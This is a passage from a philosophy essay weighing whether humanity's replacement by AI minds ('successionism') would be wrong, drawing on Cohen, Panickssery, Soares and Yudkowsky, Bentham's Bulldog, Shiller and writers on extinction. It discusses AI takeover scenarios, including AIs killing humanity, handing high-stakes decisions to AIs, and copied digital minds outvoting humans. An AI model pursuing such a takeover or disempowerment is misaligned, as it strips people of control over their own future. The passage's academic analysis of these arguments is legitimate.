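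If we apply Cohen's bias in favour of existing value to humanity, it gives a reason against replacement even if every admissible weighting puts AI ahead. *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) points out that the bias is not absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. We therefore can't tell from Cohen's argument how much better a machine future would have to be to justify replacing us.

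Under Shiller's plan, every living person could also live out her life, but humanity would end, along with its languages and traditions. A follower of Cohen therefore has to value humanity as a particular thing, as well as the people who belong to it. That seems possible, since people mourn a language when its last speaker dies of old age.

A successionist could try to fit Cohen's examples into a ranking. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that someone who judges actions by their results can treat historical significance as valuable in itself. Humanity's history would then count in favour of a human future, but a good enough machine future could outweigh it. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) explains the bias by our attachments, which are painful to sever. If people became as attached to artificial beings as they are to humanity,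 this reason for preferring a human future would weaken.

The successionist could also propose changing humans slowly. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, find no sweeping objection to enhancement in Cohen's view. They think it may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable about humans, though it may limit how we pursue them. Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things would also give us a reason to keep valuable machine minds once they existed, because it doesn't favour humans as such.

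### Preferring our own descendants

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She admits that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, so her objection doesn't depend on ranking humans above AI.

Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and endorses it, much as chimpanzee-like ancestors gave rise to us. In her contrasting example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants.

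A successionist can point out that people also have inborn urges to hurt their rivals, which we try to control, so a preference isn't justified just because it is inborn. But most people who think carefully about their love for their children still endorse it. Shiller raises a more serious objection by comparing attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race. A mother can feed her own child first without thinking that other children matter less, but she has a relationship with that child. She has never met most of humanity, so her preference for the species needs further defence.

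Artificial beings might also come to count as our descendants, since adoption shows that someone can be your child without being your biological descendant. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly through a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after ours. People who raised such beings as their children might want them to inherit the Earth. Panickssery could reply that the chimpanzees raised the llamas too, but they raised them for meat rather than as their children.

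Her preference gives people who share it a reason to have children, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to. That reason may be enough to defeat Shiller's plan in practice. He would let anyone have children, so if enough people wanted human grandchildren, humanity would not die out.

### Rights, consent and sharing the future

Killing everyone alive would be wrong even if our killers had better minds. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill us all, make this point in "Why don't you care about the values of any entities", a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They welcome the idea that new minds might one day surpass humanity, but call wiping us out "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They also doubt that the AI that killed us would be conscious or would fill the universe with conscious minds.

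Shiller can agree with Soares and Yudkowsky about the killing, because he rejects force. But they also suggest that humans could live alongside new kinds of minds. If a human future and a machine future are on a par, a shared one might be better than both, as a mixture of two juices can taste better than either alone. Shiller would answer that people use more resources than artificial beings, so the resources for every human city could instead support a larger number of good artificial lives. This answer relies on adding up lives, which someone who is neutral about creating happy people will reject.

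Handing over power raises a different question of consent, because people could lose control of their future without anyone dying. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for letting well-tested AIs make most high-stakes decisions, though not for human extinction. He replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by saying that denying rights to digital minds could disenfranchise far more beings. Digital minds could become so numerous that giving them votes might be enough to hand over power. He also notes that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them.

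If digital minds really had interests of their own, excluding them from a vote would be a serious wrong. But a company that can copy minds could create enough voters to win. If it ran ten billion copies that all supported ending human births, they would outvote all eight billion humans. The result might be formally democratic, but it would not show that the humans consented.

### Peaceful extinction

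Now suppose that everyone freely stopped having children and that the machines they left behind flourished. Nobody would have killed anyone or violated anyone's rights, so it would be harder to say what had gone wrong. Philosophers who write about human extinction give three main kinds of answer.

Some think that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that lead up to it. Narveson, for example, thinks that we have no duty to keep humanity going if people choose not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did not harm living people against their will, they could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. On these views, peaceful replacement would not be wrong, whether or not AI had better minds, but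 a violent takeover would be terrible.

Others think we would also lose whatever humanity might have gone on to have or do. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. But if the loss consists of future happiness, flourishing machines could make up for it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, so replacement by such machines might not count as human extinction. Cohen and Panickssery give reasons to think something would still be missing, because happy machines would not be the humanity that existed before and, on Panickssery's view, would not be our descendants either.

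A third group thinks it would be better if there were no humans. David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, and he accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children. Shiller also favours a peaceful end to humanity, but Benatar's concern about suffering would count against creating artificial beings that could feel pain. Some environmentalists want humans to die out for the sake of the rest of nature. Their aim would conflict with Shiller's suggestion, in a note, that it is about as plausible to say we should replace all animal life on Earth as well.
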